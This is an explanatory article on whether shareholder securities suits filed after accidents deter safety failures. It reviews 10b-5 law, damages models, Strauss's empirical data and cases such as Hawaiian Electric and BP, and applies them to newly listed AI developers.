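# Would shareholder lawsuits after accidents deter safety failures at listed AI developers?

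## How a fall in the share price after an accident becomes a lawsuit

An event-driven suit is a securities lawsuit that investors file after a company suffers a disaster, data breach or product failure and its share price falls. The investors claim that they paid too much for their shares because the company misled them about how likely the accident was; they do not sue over the accident itself. In a small current case, shares in York Space Systems, a Colorado satellite maker, dropped over software problems and securities fraud litigation followed, according to International Business Times' *York Space Systems Shares Rise 3.8% Even As Securities Fraud Lawsuits Loom* (2026). The threat of such a suit gives a company another reason to prevent accidents, but lawyers disagree about whether that incentive is strong, or even whether it encourages the right conduct.

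The question reached the AI industry in 2026, when two developers of advanced AI models sold shares to the public for the first time. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies this large can lose enormous sums on paper very quickly. Shortly after its listing SpaceX shed more than $600 billion of market value in three trading sessions, by the count in Global News' *SpaceX stock value drops $600B in 3 days after initial launch* (2026). If an accident caused a fall of that size and buyers recovered one per cent of it, the company would owe them $6 billion. (SpaceX's listing terms prohibit investor class actions, a ban that lawyers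 expect investors to challenge, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.)

### What the buyers have to prove

Most event-driven suits rest on Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They are usually securities class actions, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares in a given period. Investors sue this way because many of them have similar claims and cannot afford a case of their own, according to the law firm Glaser Weil. The teaching collection Open Casebook notes that they must prove elements similar to those of ordinary fraud, though courts have changed one of them considerably.

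Suppose the chief executive of a chemical company tells investors that its plants have rigorous safety systems. A plant then explodes, the shares lose half their value, and investors sue.

To sue after an explosion, investors must identify a particular statement that was false, or that misled by leaving something out, because the explosion alone does not prove that the chief executive lied. The statement must also concern something important enough to affect a decision to buy (the legal word is "material"). Investors could challenge "We inspect every valve each month" if nobody inspected the valves. "Safety is our priority" is harder to challenge, because hardly any evidence could show it to be false. Investors also have limited grounds to sue over what a company leaves out. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), Macquarie had not discussed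 a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, although its subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. It later announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its shares fell 41%. The Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5 covers lies and half-truths but not pure silence. Even if another SEC regulation requires a company to disclose something, investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over the omission only if it made some statement misleading.

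The investors must also show scienter, meaning that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. Careless engineering is not enough, nor is an executive's honest belief in a flawed safety report. Accident cases are often weak on this point because the engineers who knew about a defect are seldom the people who spoke to investors. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, doubted that BP knew its Deepwater Horizon rig was likely to explode in 2010, or that it deliberately hid such a remote risk. *A Rising Threat* (Pincus 2018), an attack on event-driven suits written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes him with approval.

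Courts have relaxed the requirement of reliance. A fraud victim must ordinarily have heard the lie and acted on it, but almost nobody who buys a share has listened to the company's safety presentation. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court allowed investors to use a presumption of reliance called fraud on the market. Under this presumption, the price in an efficient market reflects all important public information, including false statements, so anyone who buys at that price relies on those statements indirectly. The Court refused to overrule the presumption in 2014 (SCOTUSblog, *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc*, 2014). Without it, each buyer would have to prove reliance separately, and a class action would rarely be workable. The company can still rebut the presumption by showing that its statement never affected the price.

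The investors must then show that the statement caused their loss, which lawyers call loss causation. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that an inflated purchase price is not a loss in itself. Somebody who buys at an inflated price and sells before the truth comes out has passed the inflation on to the next buyer. A later fall in the price doesn't prove much on its own either, because it might reflect changed economic conditions or new facts about the firm or its industry, as Justice Breyer wrote in the opinion, according to The New York Times. In an event-driven suit, the investors argue that the accident revealed the truth, for example that an explosion showed the safety systems were poor, and that the share price fell to correct for it.

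Damages are meant to compensate shareholders for the price inflation, the amount by which the misleading statement kept the share price above what it would otherwise have been. The company owes this amount on each share that class members bought during the class period and still held when the inflation disappeared.

### From complaint to settlement

The company usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, and many suits end there. Since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors have had to plead their case in detail, and courts have frozen discovery (the stage at which investors could demand internal documents) while the motion is pending, as Savett and Parker explain in *After the Fall*. Investors therefore have to base their allegations about what executives knew on other sources, some of them weak. One complaint alleged that Johnson & Johnson had known for decades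 that there was asbestos in its baby powder. According to Coffee, the support for that allegation was a press release from the personal injury lawyers who were suing the company.

If the suit survives, the investors get the documents, the defence bills grow, and the parties nearly always settle. Pincus counts 14 trials between 1997 and 2014, against 3,938 dismissals and settlements. Much of the money comes from directors' and officers' insurance, which pays defence costs and settlements when shareholders sue a company or its leaders. This leads to the objection that the payments are circular, with shareholders funding payments to other shareholders.

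An accident can also lead to a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf over how they ran the business, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholders don't need to have bought at an inflated price, and directors can be sued even if the company never made a statement about safety. Derivative suits seem a better fit for safety failures because they can directly address whether the board monitored the risk. Shareholders usually bring an oversight claim (also called a Caremark claim), which alleges that directors in bad faith failed to set up or heed a system for monitoring a central risk. The best-known example after an accident is the suit over Boeing's 737 MAX.

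### How much of the fall comes from the lie

Investors who sue after a disaster often cite the size of the drop in the share price. Fox and Mitts (2022) argue in *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* that the drop on the day of the disaster is almost never a reasonable measure of how inflated the price was.

Suppose a share would be worth $100 if a disaster were impossible, and $50 after one happened. Investors believe the chance of a disaster is 1%, so they pay $99.50. The company knows that the real chance is 3%. If it had told investors, they would have paid $98.50, so each buyer overpaid by $1. Then the disaster happens and the price falls by $49.50, to $50. If investors had known the real risk, the drop would have been $48.50. The concealment therefore accounts for $1 of the $49.50 drop, or about 2%.

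| | Price with investors misled | Price with investors informed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | $99.50 | $98.50 |
| After the disaster | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Drop | $49.50 | $48.50 |

If class members hold 100 million shares, the company owes them $100 million if damages are $1 a share and almost $5 billion if they are $49.50 a share. The company does not dispute that the price fell by $49.50. The dispute is over what caused the fall, and nearly all of it was due to the disaster itself.

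If the aim is deterrence, damages of $1 a share are probably too low. In 97 cases out of 100 the disaster never happens, the truth probably stays hidden, and no one sues. A company that expects to pay $1 a share in the other three cases faces an average cost of three cents for a concealment worth $1. If it expects to pay the full $49.50 drop, the average cost is about $1.49, which is much closer to what the concealment is worth. But the two amounts are close only because the company greatly understated the risk. Damages based on the full drop punish a trivial understatement almost as heavily. If investors had believed the chance of disaster was 2.9%, the concealment would have been worth only five cents a share, but the company would still face an average cost of $1.46.

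Fox and Mitts would instead change the test for liability. If a company intentionally made a false statement, a court would first ask whether its share price rose when it did so. The company would be liable if the rise met a threshold, which lawmakers or judges would set by weighing the costs and benefits of hearing such cases. If the rise was smaller, the court would ask how the market would have reacted had the company said nothing. If silence would not have worried investors, the statement had little effect and the company would not be liable. If silence would have looked bad, the statement may have kept the price from falling, so the court would also consider the later drop. That drop could establish liability only if it was a reliable proxy for how much the statement had inflated the price and met the same threshold.

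By their own account, the fall in price after a disaster is almost never a reliable proxy for the effect of the earlier reassuring statement. An event-driven suit would then depend mostly on whether the price visibly moved on the day of that statement. In the example, it would have risen by about 1%, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary day's movement. Their test would therefore probably end many suits over real lies, as well as baseless ones.

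The Supreme Court has moved slightly in this direction. In a 2021 case against the bank Goldman Sachs, investors argued that bland statements had kept an already inflated share price from falling. The Court answered that inferring the earlier inflation from a later drop "starts to break down when there is a mismatch" between what the company said and what later came out (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2021). A general assurance about safety and a report of a specific explosion are mismatched in this way.

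### What a suit adds to the reasons for spending on safety

In a simplified case, a suit follows some share of disasters, regardless of what the company said. The company's operational safety investment, *s*, is the money, staff and time it puts into preventing accidents, breaches and failures. The chance of a disaster, *p*, falls as *s* rises, but each further dollar reduces it by less. A disaster costs the company *L*, which includes wrecked equipment, lost customers, fines and compensation, to the extent that the company itself bears them. A company that wants to minimise its total cost, *s* + *pL*, spends on safety until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

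If shareholders sue after a disaster, the suit succeeds with probability *q* and then costs the company *C*, so the company's expected total cost becomes *s* + *p*(*L* + *qC*). Each reduction in *p* therefore saves the company more, and it spends more on safety before stopping.

How much the threat of a suit changes safety spending depends on how *qC*, the expected cost of the suit, compares with *L*, the company's other losses from the disaster. Take an invented example in which a company would lose $10 billion in a disaster. With no safety spending, the chance of a disaster is 10% a year, and each additional $69 million a year halves it. The company minimizes its total expected cost by spending about $230 million a year, which brings the chance down to 1%. If there is also a 40% chance that a disaster leads to a suit costing $500 million, the expected loss from a disaster rises by $200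 million, or 2%. The company now spends about $232 million, and the chance of a disaster falls to 0.98%. A suit that added $5 billion to the expected loss would have a larger effect, raising spending to about $271 million and lowering the chance of a disaster to roughly 0.67%. With any similar curve, a suit that is small relative to the company's other losses changes very little.

The damages investors can claim grow with the fall in the share price, and the price falls because the company itself has suffered a loss. Shareholder suits therefore add the most deterrence where a company already had the strongest reasons to be careful. Harm to outsiders that never reaches the company's accounts does little to lower the share price, and without a fall investors have nothing to sue over. If an AI system injures people who cannot make its developer pay, shareholder suits will not supply the missing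 deterrent.

The model also overstates how well the suits deter accidents, because it treats them as a penalty for the accident, while Rule 10b-5 penalises misleading statements. A company can lower its exposure by preventing the accident, which reduces *p*, but it can also leave *p* unchanged and reduce *q* by warning investors more or telling them less.

In the example, the company's shares fall by only a dollar when it admits that the risk is 3%, and nobody can say that it hid the danger if the disaster comes. But the warning itself leaves the risk at 3%. Honest warnings might still improve safety indirectly, and this is probably the best argument that a rule about statements can prevent accidents. Once investors know the true risk, cutting it from 3% to 2% adds 50 cents to the share price, which managers will care about. This only works if investors can see the improvement. They can count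 refinery fires, but it is much harder to judge whether an AI developer has made its models less likely to cause a catastrophe.

An even easier way for a company to limit its liability is to say less. After *Macquarie*, if it stays silent about its safety systems, investors have no statement to challenge as false. The main drawback, which Fox and Mitts raise, is that investors used to reassurance may take silence as bad news. Companies new to the stock exchange also face an exception. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving required facts out of the registration statement, the document a company files in order to sell shares to the public. SpaceX and Anthropic could not simply stay silent there. They have more room to do so in later press releases and safety reports. A detailed public promise about safety, which outsiders might want for other reasons, is also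 the sort of statement that investors can sue over.

### Abuse or deterrent

The best-known dispute over event-driven suits, in 2018 and 2019, was between lawyers with clients on opposite sides. Pincus, of Mayer Brown, wrote a report for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits against business. In *Event-Driven Litigation Defense*, Reiser and Toll of Cohen Milstein, a firm that represents investors, responded to his report and a second one from the institute.

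Pincus argues that fraud claims after accidents are seldom sound, because accidents are unpredictable and companies say only general things about avoiding them. The victims, he adds, have their own lawsuits. He thinks the enormous price drop attracts plaintiffs' lawyers, though he notes, as Fox and Mitts later would, that most of the drop comes from the event itself. The lawyers also have leverage, because a securities case keeps the accident in the news for years and the company will pay to end it. Pincus also points to a decline in accounting cases. Companies restated their accounts 1,859 times in 2006 but only 533 times in 2017, so lawyers who had relied on accounting fraud needed other work. Newer law firms, which lacked big pension funds as clients, began filing quickly after disasters.

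The story about supply is plausible, but his evidence that the suits are meritless is weaker. He emphasizes that investors filed 412 securities class actions in 2017, against an average of 190 a year from 2008 to 2016, but the 2017 figure includes a wave of merger cases that had just moved from Delaware's state courts. He also points to rising dismissals. Baseless claims would produce those, but so would a rule that denies investors any documents until they show what executives knew.

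Reiser and Toll reply that a reckless company leaves two groups of victims, the people it injures and the shareholders it deceived. They compare blaming the suits for the damage to blaming a fire's damage on the number of firefighters at the scene. Their main example is BP, where investors learned only in discovery that a safety system the company had promised for all its operations did not cover the rigs it hired. This is a good answer to the claim that companies say nothing specific enough to be false. They discuss deterrence only briefly, arguing that companies that might conceal or misrepresent their operations will think twice because investors will hold them to account. That argument concerns only concealment, which a company can avoid by being candid about a dangerous plant without making it safer.

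Each side also cites a figure that better supports the other's case. Reiser and Toll argue that the suits do not burden business, citing an estimate that companies' exposure to claims under Rule 10b-5's parent statute is about 0.25% of the American stock market's value. In the model above, a cost that small deters very little, though it is an average over all companies, and the few that suffer disasters face far more. Pincus argues that the suits do harm, citing a finding that the filing alone reduces a company's value by 3.5% on average. That loss would be a real deterrent if it is caused by the suit rather than by the bad news behind it.

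Their main disagreement also affects how directly the suits bear on safety. If Pincus is right that lawyers sue after any disaster, whatever the company had said, and that companies pay regardless of the merits, the suits amount to a rough fine on accidents. Companies can avoid that fine by having fewer accidents, but not by being candid. If Reiser and Toll are right that judges sort the strong cases from the weak, honest companies escape and the suits reward honesty, which makes the system fairer to companies but less directly tied to safety.

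Reiser and Toll's closest evidence on how companies behave is a 2016 study by Stephen Choi and Adam Pritchard, which found that top officers resigned more often in connection with private class actions than with SEC investigations. The threat of losing their jobs could influence the people who set safety budgets in a way that an insured settlement does not. But the study compared securities suits and SEC investigations in general, not only those that follow accidents, and after a disaster an executive may well be forced out even if no one sues. Reiser and Toll name no company that spent more on safety because its shareholders had sued or because it feared they would.

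## How about 500 suits ended, who paid and who was paid

Pincus and the investors' lawyers who answered him argued mostly from individual cases. Emily Strauss, a law professor at Duke University, gathered outcomes more systematically in *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2022). She took 487 securities class actions that investors had filed between 2010 and 2015 from a Stanford Law School database. She dropped those that challenged mergers and sorted the remaining 399 by whom the alleged misconduct had hurt most directly. Shareholders were the direct victims if, for example, managers published forecasts that they knew they would miss. If a carmaker knowingly sold cars whose batteries caught fire, the direct victims were drivers, although shareholders lost money too.

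Strauss calls a suit event-driven if outsiders were the main victims of the misconduct, and 66 of the 399 suits (16.5%) met that test. In one of her examples, a company ignores warnings about a drug already on sale. A suit over that would count, because patients are hurt first. A suit against a company that exaggerated a new drug's chances of approval would not, because no patient is taking the drug yet and only investors are hurt. The definition includes some misconduct that isn't accidental, such as false advertising, and excludes accidents that destroy only the company's own property.

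Strauss also left out financial, utility and service companies. That may have excluded many software businesses, which standard American industry codes classify as services. Her categories do not include data breaches.

### Why investors did better after harm to outsiders

| | Outsiders hurt first (66 suits) | Shareholders hurt first (333 suits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in dismissal | 36% | 55% |
| Average settlement, counting dismissed suits as zero | $24.3 million | $7.2 million |
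| Average settlement among suits that settled | about $38 million | about $16 million |
| Complaint cited a government investigation | 88% | 24% |
| Complaint cited only agencies other than the SEC | 71% | 4.5% |
| An institution, such as a pension fund, led the suit | 70% | 42% |
| Average assets of the company | $29.6 billion | $8.0 billion |

Company size probably explains part of the gap in settlements, because shareholders of a large company can claim larger losses. The lower dismissal rate is harder to explain. Event-driven suits were still about 20 percentage points less likely to be dismissed after Strauss controlled for the company's size, the length of the class period, the court, the type of lead investor, corrected accounts and any SEC investigation. She also found a large difference in settlement amounts, but she counted dismissed suits as zero, so the lower dismissal rate probably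 explains much of that difference.

Strauss thinks the investors succeeded mainly because someone else had already investigated. After a disaster, a drug or environmental regulator often makes public the detailed facts that investors need to defeat a motion to dismiss. Across all 487 suits, the dismissal rate was 65% when the complaint cited no investigation, 44% when it cited only agencies other than the SEC, and 32% when it cited the SEC. Official inquiries and harm to outsiders occur together so often in her sample that it is hard to tell which of the two helps investors. Still, she thinks a rule against citing inquiries by agencies other than the SEC would dramatically reduce the success of event-driven suits. By the same logic, investors would have far fewer facts to support a complaint after an AI accident that no agency investigated.

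Her result is also mostly about medicine, since roughly two thirds of the event-driven suits concerned health care, chiefly faulty drugs and devices. Eight concerned the environment, including oil spills, and four concerned motor vehicles. Outside health care, half the suits ended in dismissal, close to the 55% for ordinary suits. The difference Strauss found for these suits was in the same direction but not statistically significant, probably because there were so few. The evidence is therefore fairly good for dangerous drugs but thin for accidents involving oil rigs and cars, which look more like those an AI developer might have.

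Strauss's data do count against Pincus's claim that newer law firms without big pension funds as clients were to blame. In her sample, pension funds helped lead 60% of the event-driven suits, and a leading plaintiffs' firm took part in 85% of them, compared with 57% of the other suits. She adds that most complaints about newer firms came after the years she studied, so the business may have changed.

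The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, suspects that it did. The blogger was responding to Daniel Barenbaum and Michael Dark, two lawyers for investors, who had used Strauss's results to defend event-driven suits. They argued that many employees can describe what went wrong in an industrial disaster, whereas only a few finance executives may know about an accounting fraud. The blogger expects a study of later years to find many more event-driven suits and a much higher dismissal rate. He cites nearly 70 suits that followed the COVID-19 outbreak, in which judges had granted almost every motion to dismiss they had decided by 2023.

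More recent figures for securities class actions of all kinds fit his view, though they do not separate out suits over accidents. The consultancy NERA counted 155 dismissals and 79 settlements in 2025 (Flores, Starykh and Velikova, *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*). It counted 65 dismissals and 40 settlements in the first half of 2026 (NERA, *Federal Filings Rise in the First Half of 2026*, 2026).

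Strauss does not conclude that the suits were sound, even in the years she studied. Large settlements, institutional lead plaintiffs and government investigations, which researchers often treat as signs of merit, have other explanations here. After a disaster, a company is usually fighting regulators and injured people as well as investors. It may pay the investors to end one of those disputes, to get the story out of the news, or to avoid a ruling that other claimants could use. Pension funds may pick these suits because the companies are rich and the damaging facts are already public.

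The investigations are also ambiguous evidence that a company deceived its investors. A drug regulator's inspection may prove only that a factory was contaminated. It also exposes a lie if the company had told investors about specific hygiene measures that did not exist. But managers may have said nothing specific, or may have honestly misjudged a remote risk, and after a catastrophe it is easy to believe that they must have seen it coming.

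### Suits in which only shareholders recovered

Strauss also searched court filings and press reports for what regulators and injured outsiders obtained from the same companies. For this search she added two suits that investors had brought under different rules, bringing the total to 68 suits.

| Who pursued the company | Suits or investigations | Number that led to payment | Median payment | Average payment |
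|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 68 | 42 | $11 million | $38.2 million |
| Regulators | 60 | 30 | $60 million | $1.15 billion |
| Injured outsiders | 45 | 28 | $153 million | $849 million |

In about a fifth of the event-driven suits, shareholders recovered money but neither the injured outsiders nor any regulator did. (Strauss gives the number as 15 in one passage and 20 in another; 15 fits "about a fifth" better.) For example, investors accused Atossa Genetics of marketing a breast cancer test as equivalent to a mammogram when it did not work. Shareholders received $3.5 million. The Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter but imposed no penalty, and Strauss found no suit by patients. In a related case, investors accused Caesarstone of poor workplace standards. Its workers had developed the lung disease silicosis, and some had died. The federal workplace safety agency fined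 the company only $7,619, while shareholders recovered $2.2 million and the workers about $2.6 million.

Cases like these are the best evidence in her study that shareholder suits can reach misconduct that other penalties miss. But nearly all the event-driven suits followed some government action, so where a regulator imposed no fine, it may have decided that the company did not deserve one. The company may then have paid investors only because settling cost less than fighting the suit. Lawyers often treat a settlement of $3 million or less as a sign of a nuisance suit, and the median in this group was $3.2 million. Strauss also warns that companies often settle privately with the people they injure, so some of these outsiders may have received money after all.

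Multiplying the average payments in the table by the number of payments gives a total of about $60 billion, of which shareholders received $1.6 billion, or less than 3%. A few huge cases account for most of that total. Still, a company estimating what a disaster would cost it should usually worry far more about regulators and victims than about its shareholders.

### Where the money goes after a settlement

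The 2023 fire in Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, killed more than 100 people and destroyed 2,200 structures, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). Investors in the local utility, Hawaiian Electric, claimed that it had misrepresented how it managed wildfire risk. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to a $47.75 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hawaiian Electric Reaches $48 Million Wildfire Investor Deal* (2026).

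Hawaiian Electric said the money would come from insurance. The class's lawyers could receive up to $15.9 million in fees, a third of the total, plus up to $500,000 in expenses, according to Claim Depot's *Hawaiian Electric $47.75M Securities Class Action Settlement*. The lead plaintiff could receive up to $10,000. If the court approves these amounts in full, about $31.3 million would remain for class members, less the cost of processing claims.

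The $48 million settlement is 2.8% of the estimated damages of $1.72 billion. That percentage counted in the settlement's favour when the judge gave preliminary approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hawaiian Electric, Investors Get Nod for $48 Million Settlement* (2026). After the lawyers' share, the recovery is about 1.8%, so an investor with $10,000 of estimated damages would get roughly $180 if every class member claimed. Claimants have to send in proof of their trades, and they get more if other class members don't claim.

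Shareholders had also brought derivative suits against the directors and officers. Insurers agreed to settle those suits by paying $100 million to Hawaiian Electric itself. The court found the amount fair and the lawyers' request for $25 million in fees reasonable, according to the Climate Litigation Database. If the fees come out of the $100 million, the company, which investors had accused of misleading them, keeps about $75 million. That is more than twice what the class members could share. Insurance covers both settlements, so the directors and officers pay nothing toward either.

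Hawaiian Electric agreed to pay $1.99 billion toward a $4.04 billion settlement of victims' claims over the Maui fires, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2024), the law firm that represented it. The two shareholder settlements together equal about 7% of that $1.99 billion. In the terms of the earlier model, the extra cost of being sued by shareholders, even before insurers paid it, was small compared with the loss from the disaster.

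A company can pay its shareholders more than it pays the people an accident hurt. A 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people, and a public inquiry called a cladding product made by Arconic the "primary cause" of the fire's rapid spread. Arconic paid tens of millions more to its shareholders than to survivors and the estates of the dead, according to *Common Wealth urges measures to strengthen corporate accountability in the UK*, a Housing Today article about a think-tank report. The shareholders had accused Arconic of false statements about the product's safety and settled for $74 million, as Curley (2023) reported in *$74M Arconic Grenfell Fire Deal Gets First Approval*. Their lawyers received more than $24 million in fees, according to Riggall's (2023) *Attys Get $24M Fee In Final Arconic Grenfell Fire Deal*. When the injured collect little from a company, a shareholder suit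 can be one of the larger penalties it faces, but the injured receive none of that money.

Both settlements are larger than most. Cornerstone Research's annual review, *Securities Class Action Settlements*, counts 74 settlements worth $3.0 billion in 2025. The median was $17.3 million, the highest since 1997. Half the suits took at least three and a half years to reach a settlement hearing, and about half were accompanied by a derivative suit. Its 2026 midyear edition counts 39 settlements worth $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, with a median of $20.0 million. Investors' lawyers received $797 million in fees and expenses in 2025, about 27% of the settlement money, according to The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026).

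Cornerstone also compares each settlement with the damages that investors would typically claim, which it estimates from the falls in the share price when the alleged truth came out. The median settlement in 2025 was 6.5% of those damages, or 3.0% for claims above $1 billion. By that measure Hawaiian Electric's 2.8% was about normal, although the investors had told the judge that it was more than double the usual rate for losses that large.

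In the earlier example of how much of a price drop comes from the lie, a company hid a 3% risk of disaster, which inflated its share price by $1, and the price fell by $49.50 when the disaster came. If investors claim the whole fall and settle for 3% of it, they get about $1.49 a share. The claim is far too large, but the payment happens to be roughly right as compensation. It is a weak deterrent, however, because the disaster happens in only 3 cases out of 100, and more than a third of event-driven suits in Strauss's sample ended in dismissal. The company's average cost is therefore about three cents a share, for hiding a risk that inflated the price by $1.

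### Shareholders paying shareholders

When a company pays a settlement, its shares lose value, so its shareholders bear the cost. Many of them had nothing to do with the misleading statement, and some are also members of the class, which is why critics call the payment circular.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Class members bought 40 million of them during the class period and still hold them. The company has no insurance and settles for $100 million, so each share loses $1 of value. The lawyers take 27%, which leaves $73 million, or about $1.83 for each of the 40 million shares.

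| Investor | Receives | Bears as an owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 1,000 shares during the class period | $1,825 | $1,000 | gains $825 |
| Bought 1,000 shares before it | $0 | $1,000 | loses $1,000 |
| Bought 1,000 before and 1,000 during | $1,825 | $2,000 | loses $175 |
| Large fund with 1% of all the shares and 1% of the class's shares | $730,000 | $1,000,000 | loses $270,000 |

An investor who bought shares both before and during the class period ends up poorer after a successful suit. She is compensated only for the shares she bought during that period, but the settlement lowers the value of all her shares. Long-term holders lose the most per share, although they gained nothing from the misleading statement and may never have heard it. The gains went to investors who sold at the inflated price, and they keep their profit.

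The fund loses exactly 1% of the lawyers' fees. If it owns a similar share of every listed company, it will sometimes buy at an inflated price and sometimes sell at one, and over many years these gains and losses should roughly cancel, so it doesn't need compensation. The settlements return the fund's own money to it, minus the lawyers' fees. On the 2025 figures, a fund that owned 1% of every company that settled and 1% of every class would have paid about $8 million to the investors' lawyers, not counting the companies' own legal costs.

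Strauss quotes several law professors on who pays. William Bratton and Michael Wachter write that the compensation comes "from the pockets of other innocent investors". Amanda Rose calls the suits "an exercise in pocket shifting" for diversified shareholders. Janet Cooper Alexander compares a settlement to moving money between pockets, "with about half of it dropping on the floor for lawyers to pick up". Half is more than the 27% in NERA's figures, but those exclude defence costs. The head of Chubb, an insurer with an obvious interest in the matter, said that lawyers on both sides had received half of nearly $23 billion in securities claims costs over five years.

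If an insurer pays the $100 million, the company's own shareholders avoid most of the immediate cost, but the shareholders of all insured companies still fund the payment through premiums. The diversified fund owns those companies too, so it pays about the same as before, plus its share of the insurer's overheads and profit. *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, a 2010 book by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, described an emerging consensus among scholars that compensation does not justify shareholder suits.

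The usual reply, that many investors are not diversified, is true but helps less than it seems to. Somebody who put most of her savings into one company during the class period does have a real loss that nothing else in her portfolio offsets. But employees and founders are often the least diversified owners, and many of them acquired their shares long before the class period, so they pay for everybody else. And at around two cents on the dollar, as in the Hawaiian Electric case, even an undiversified buyer gets very little.

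### Whether anyone feels the cost

Circularity is weaker as an argument about deterrence. A fine for polluting a river also falls on shareholders who had no part in the pollution, but it can still make the company more careful. The company loses the money whoever receives it. Deterrence depends on whether the people who decide on safety spending feel that loss.

For diversified shareholders, a settlement is mostly a transfer, and only the legal costs are a real loss. In the Hawaiian Electric class action, that loss is up to $16.4 million for the investors' lawyers, plus the cost of the defence, rather than the full $47.75 million settlement. Shareholders who think this way would not press a board to spend much on avoiding the suit.

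Strauss goes further and suggests that event-driven suits could make shareholders less careful. Cutting corners on safety raises profits while nobody notices. If the company gets away with it, the shareholders gain, and if it does not, they sue and recover part of their loss. She notes that public pension funds, which often lead these suits, are also the institutional investors least likely to support environmental and social proposals. The logic is neat, but the settlement figures make it hard to believe. An insurance policy that paid 2% of the damage to a house would not persuade many owners to leave the stove on. (A derivative suit avoids the problem anyway, because the money goes to the company.)

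Lawsuits are more likely to deter managers than owners. Managers' pay often depends on one company's share price, and they cannot diversify away the risk of losing their jobs. But a manager who already expects to lose his job has little to fear from a payment by the company. Strauss cites 1992 work by Jennifer Arlen and William Carney to show that much securities fraud comes from such managers. She thinks event-driven cases may be different. An executive who plays down the risk of an explosion may run a healthy company and expect to stay there, so he has more to lose. This will deter him only if he thinks someone is likely to discover what he hid, and when accidents are rare, he may reasonably expect that nobody will.

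Suits can also burden managers in ways that settlement figures don't measure and insurers don't bear. A case that lasts three and a half years takes up executives' time and can damage their reputations. If it survives the motion to dismiss, they may have to explain under oath what they knew, and the investors' lawyers can read their emails.

Another reason defenders of the suits value discovery is that it can reveal safety failures unknown outside the company, as it did at BP. Most suits end before discovery. Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed a motion to dismiss in 96% of securities class actions, according to NERA's figures in The D&O Diary. Of every 100 of those cases, investors withdrew 21, judges dismissed about 45, and about 28 went forward at least in part. The suits that survive after a disaster have usually followed an official investigation, so some of what discovery would reveal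 is already public.

Insurers can also pass the cost back to the company by raising its premiums. Charging careless companies more before any accident would reward safety directly. But directors' and officers' insurers price the risk of a lawsuit, which a company can lower by saying less about its safety systems. Strauss would therefore require companies to disclose the probability of catastrophic accidents and how managers arrived at it. Shareholders could then bring event-driven suits over false estimates, and companies could no longer stay silent. She concedes that such numbers are hard to calculate and that companies might need some legal protection for honest mistakes. An AI developer's estimate would be little more than a guess, because its worst accidents may have no precedent.

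Insurance policies have limits, however, and a claim against one of the largest AI developers is more likely to exceed them than a claim against a utility in Hawaii. SpaceX's shares lost $600 billion in three days, and a settlement worth 3% of that would be $18 billion. The largest settlement in Cornerstone Research's figures for 2017 to 2025 was just under $4 billion, adjusted for inflation. A real settlement would probably be below $18 billion, because only shares bought during the class period count and larger claims tend to settle for a smaller percentage. Even a fraction of $18 billion would probably exhaust the company's insurance, leaving it to pay the rest.

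## Industrial accidents at BP and Massey Energy

Two accidents in April 2010 led to shareholder suits that ended very differently. On April 5, methane and coal dust exploded in Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia and killed 29 miners. On April 20, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig burned and sank, and about five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. Investors sued both companies over their statements about safety. Massey's shareholders had already sued its directors over safety in 2007 and won changes in how the board monitored the mines, so Massey is a rare case in which to examine whether a suit made a later accident less likely.

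### What BP told investors

BP made its safety promises after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005. An independent commission, the Baker Panel, recommended changes in January 2007, and BP repeatedly publicised its progress on them over the next three years. Investors alleged that nothing had really changed. *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.* (Higginbotham, 2015) describes the other statements they challenged. BP had presented its Operating Management System, a common set of safety procedures, as covering all its businesses worldwide. The investors alleged that BP had not yet introduced the system in the Gulf and never mentioned that it excluded sites owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon. In 2009 BP had also filed plans with the offshore regulator for responding to a catastrophic deepwater spill. The investors alleged that it had no contingency plan and no adequate equipment.

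After the explosion, BP put the leak at about 5,000 barrels a day. The investors alleged that BP's internal estimates at the time were much higher. The true average was about 60,000.

BP could have avoided the allegation about contractors' sites by adding one sentence to its annual report saying that the system did not apply to hired rigs. Extending the system to those rigs would also have avoided the allegation, but it would have cost far more.

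### Why only the later buyers could sue as a class

The investors proposed one class for people who bought before the explosion and another for people who bought after it. Under a 2013 Supreme Court decision, *Comcast v. Behrend*, each class needed a way to measure damages that worked for all its members and matched the wrong they alleged.

Investors who bought BP shares before the disaster argued that BP had understated the risk of one, so they should recover the whole fall in the share price that it caused. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2014) rejected this method and refused to certify the class. The judge thought it would overcompensate investors, because they were claiming the full cost of the accident when BP had understated a known risk. The method also failed to separate the effects of different misstatements, and it assumed that BP's shares were overpriced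 by the same amount throughout, although BP had made the statements at different times between 2007 and 2010.

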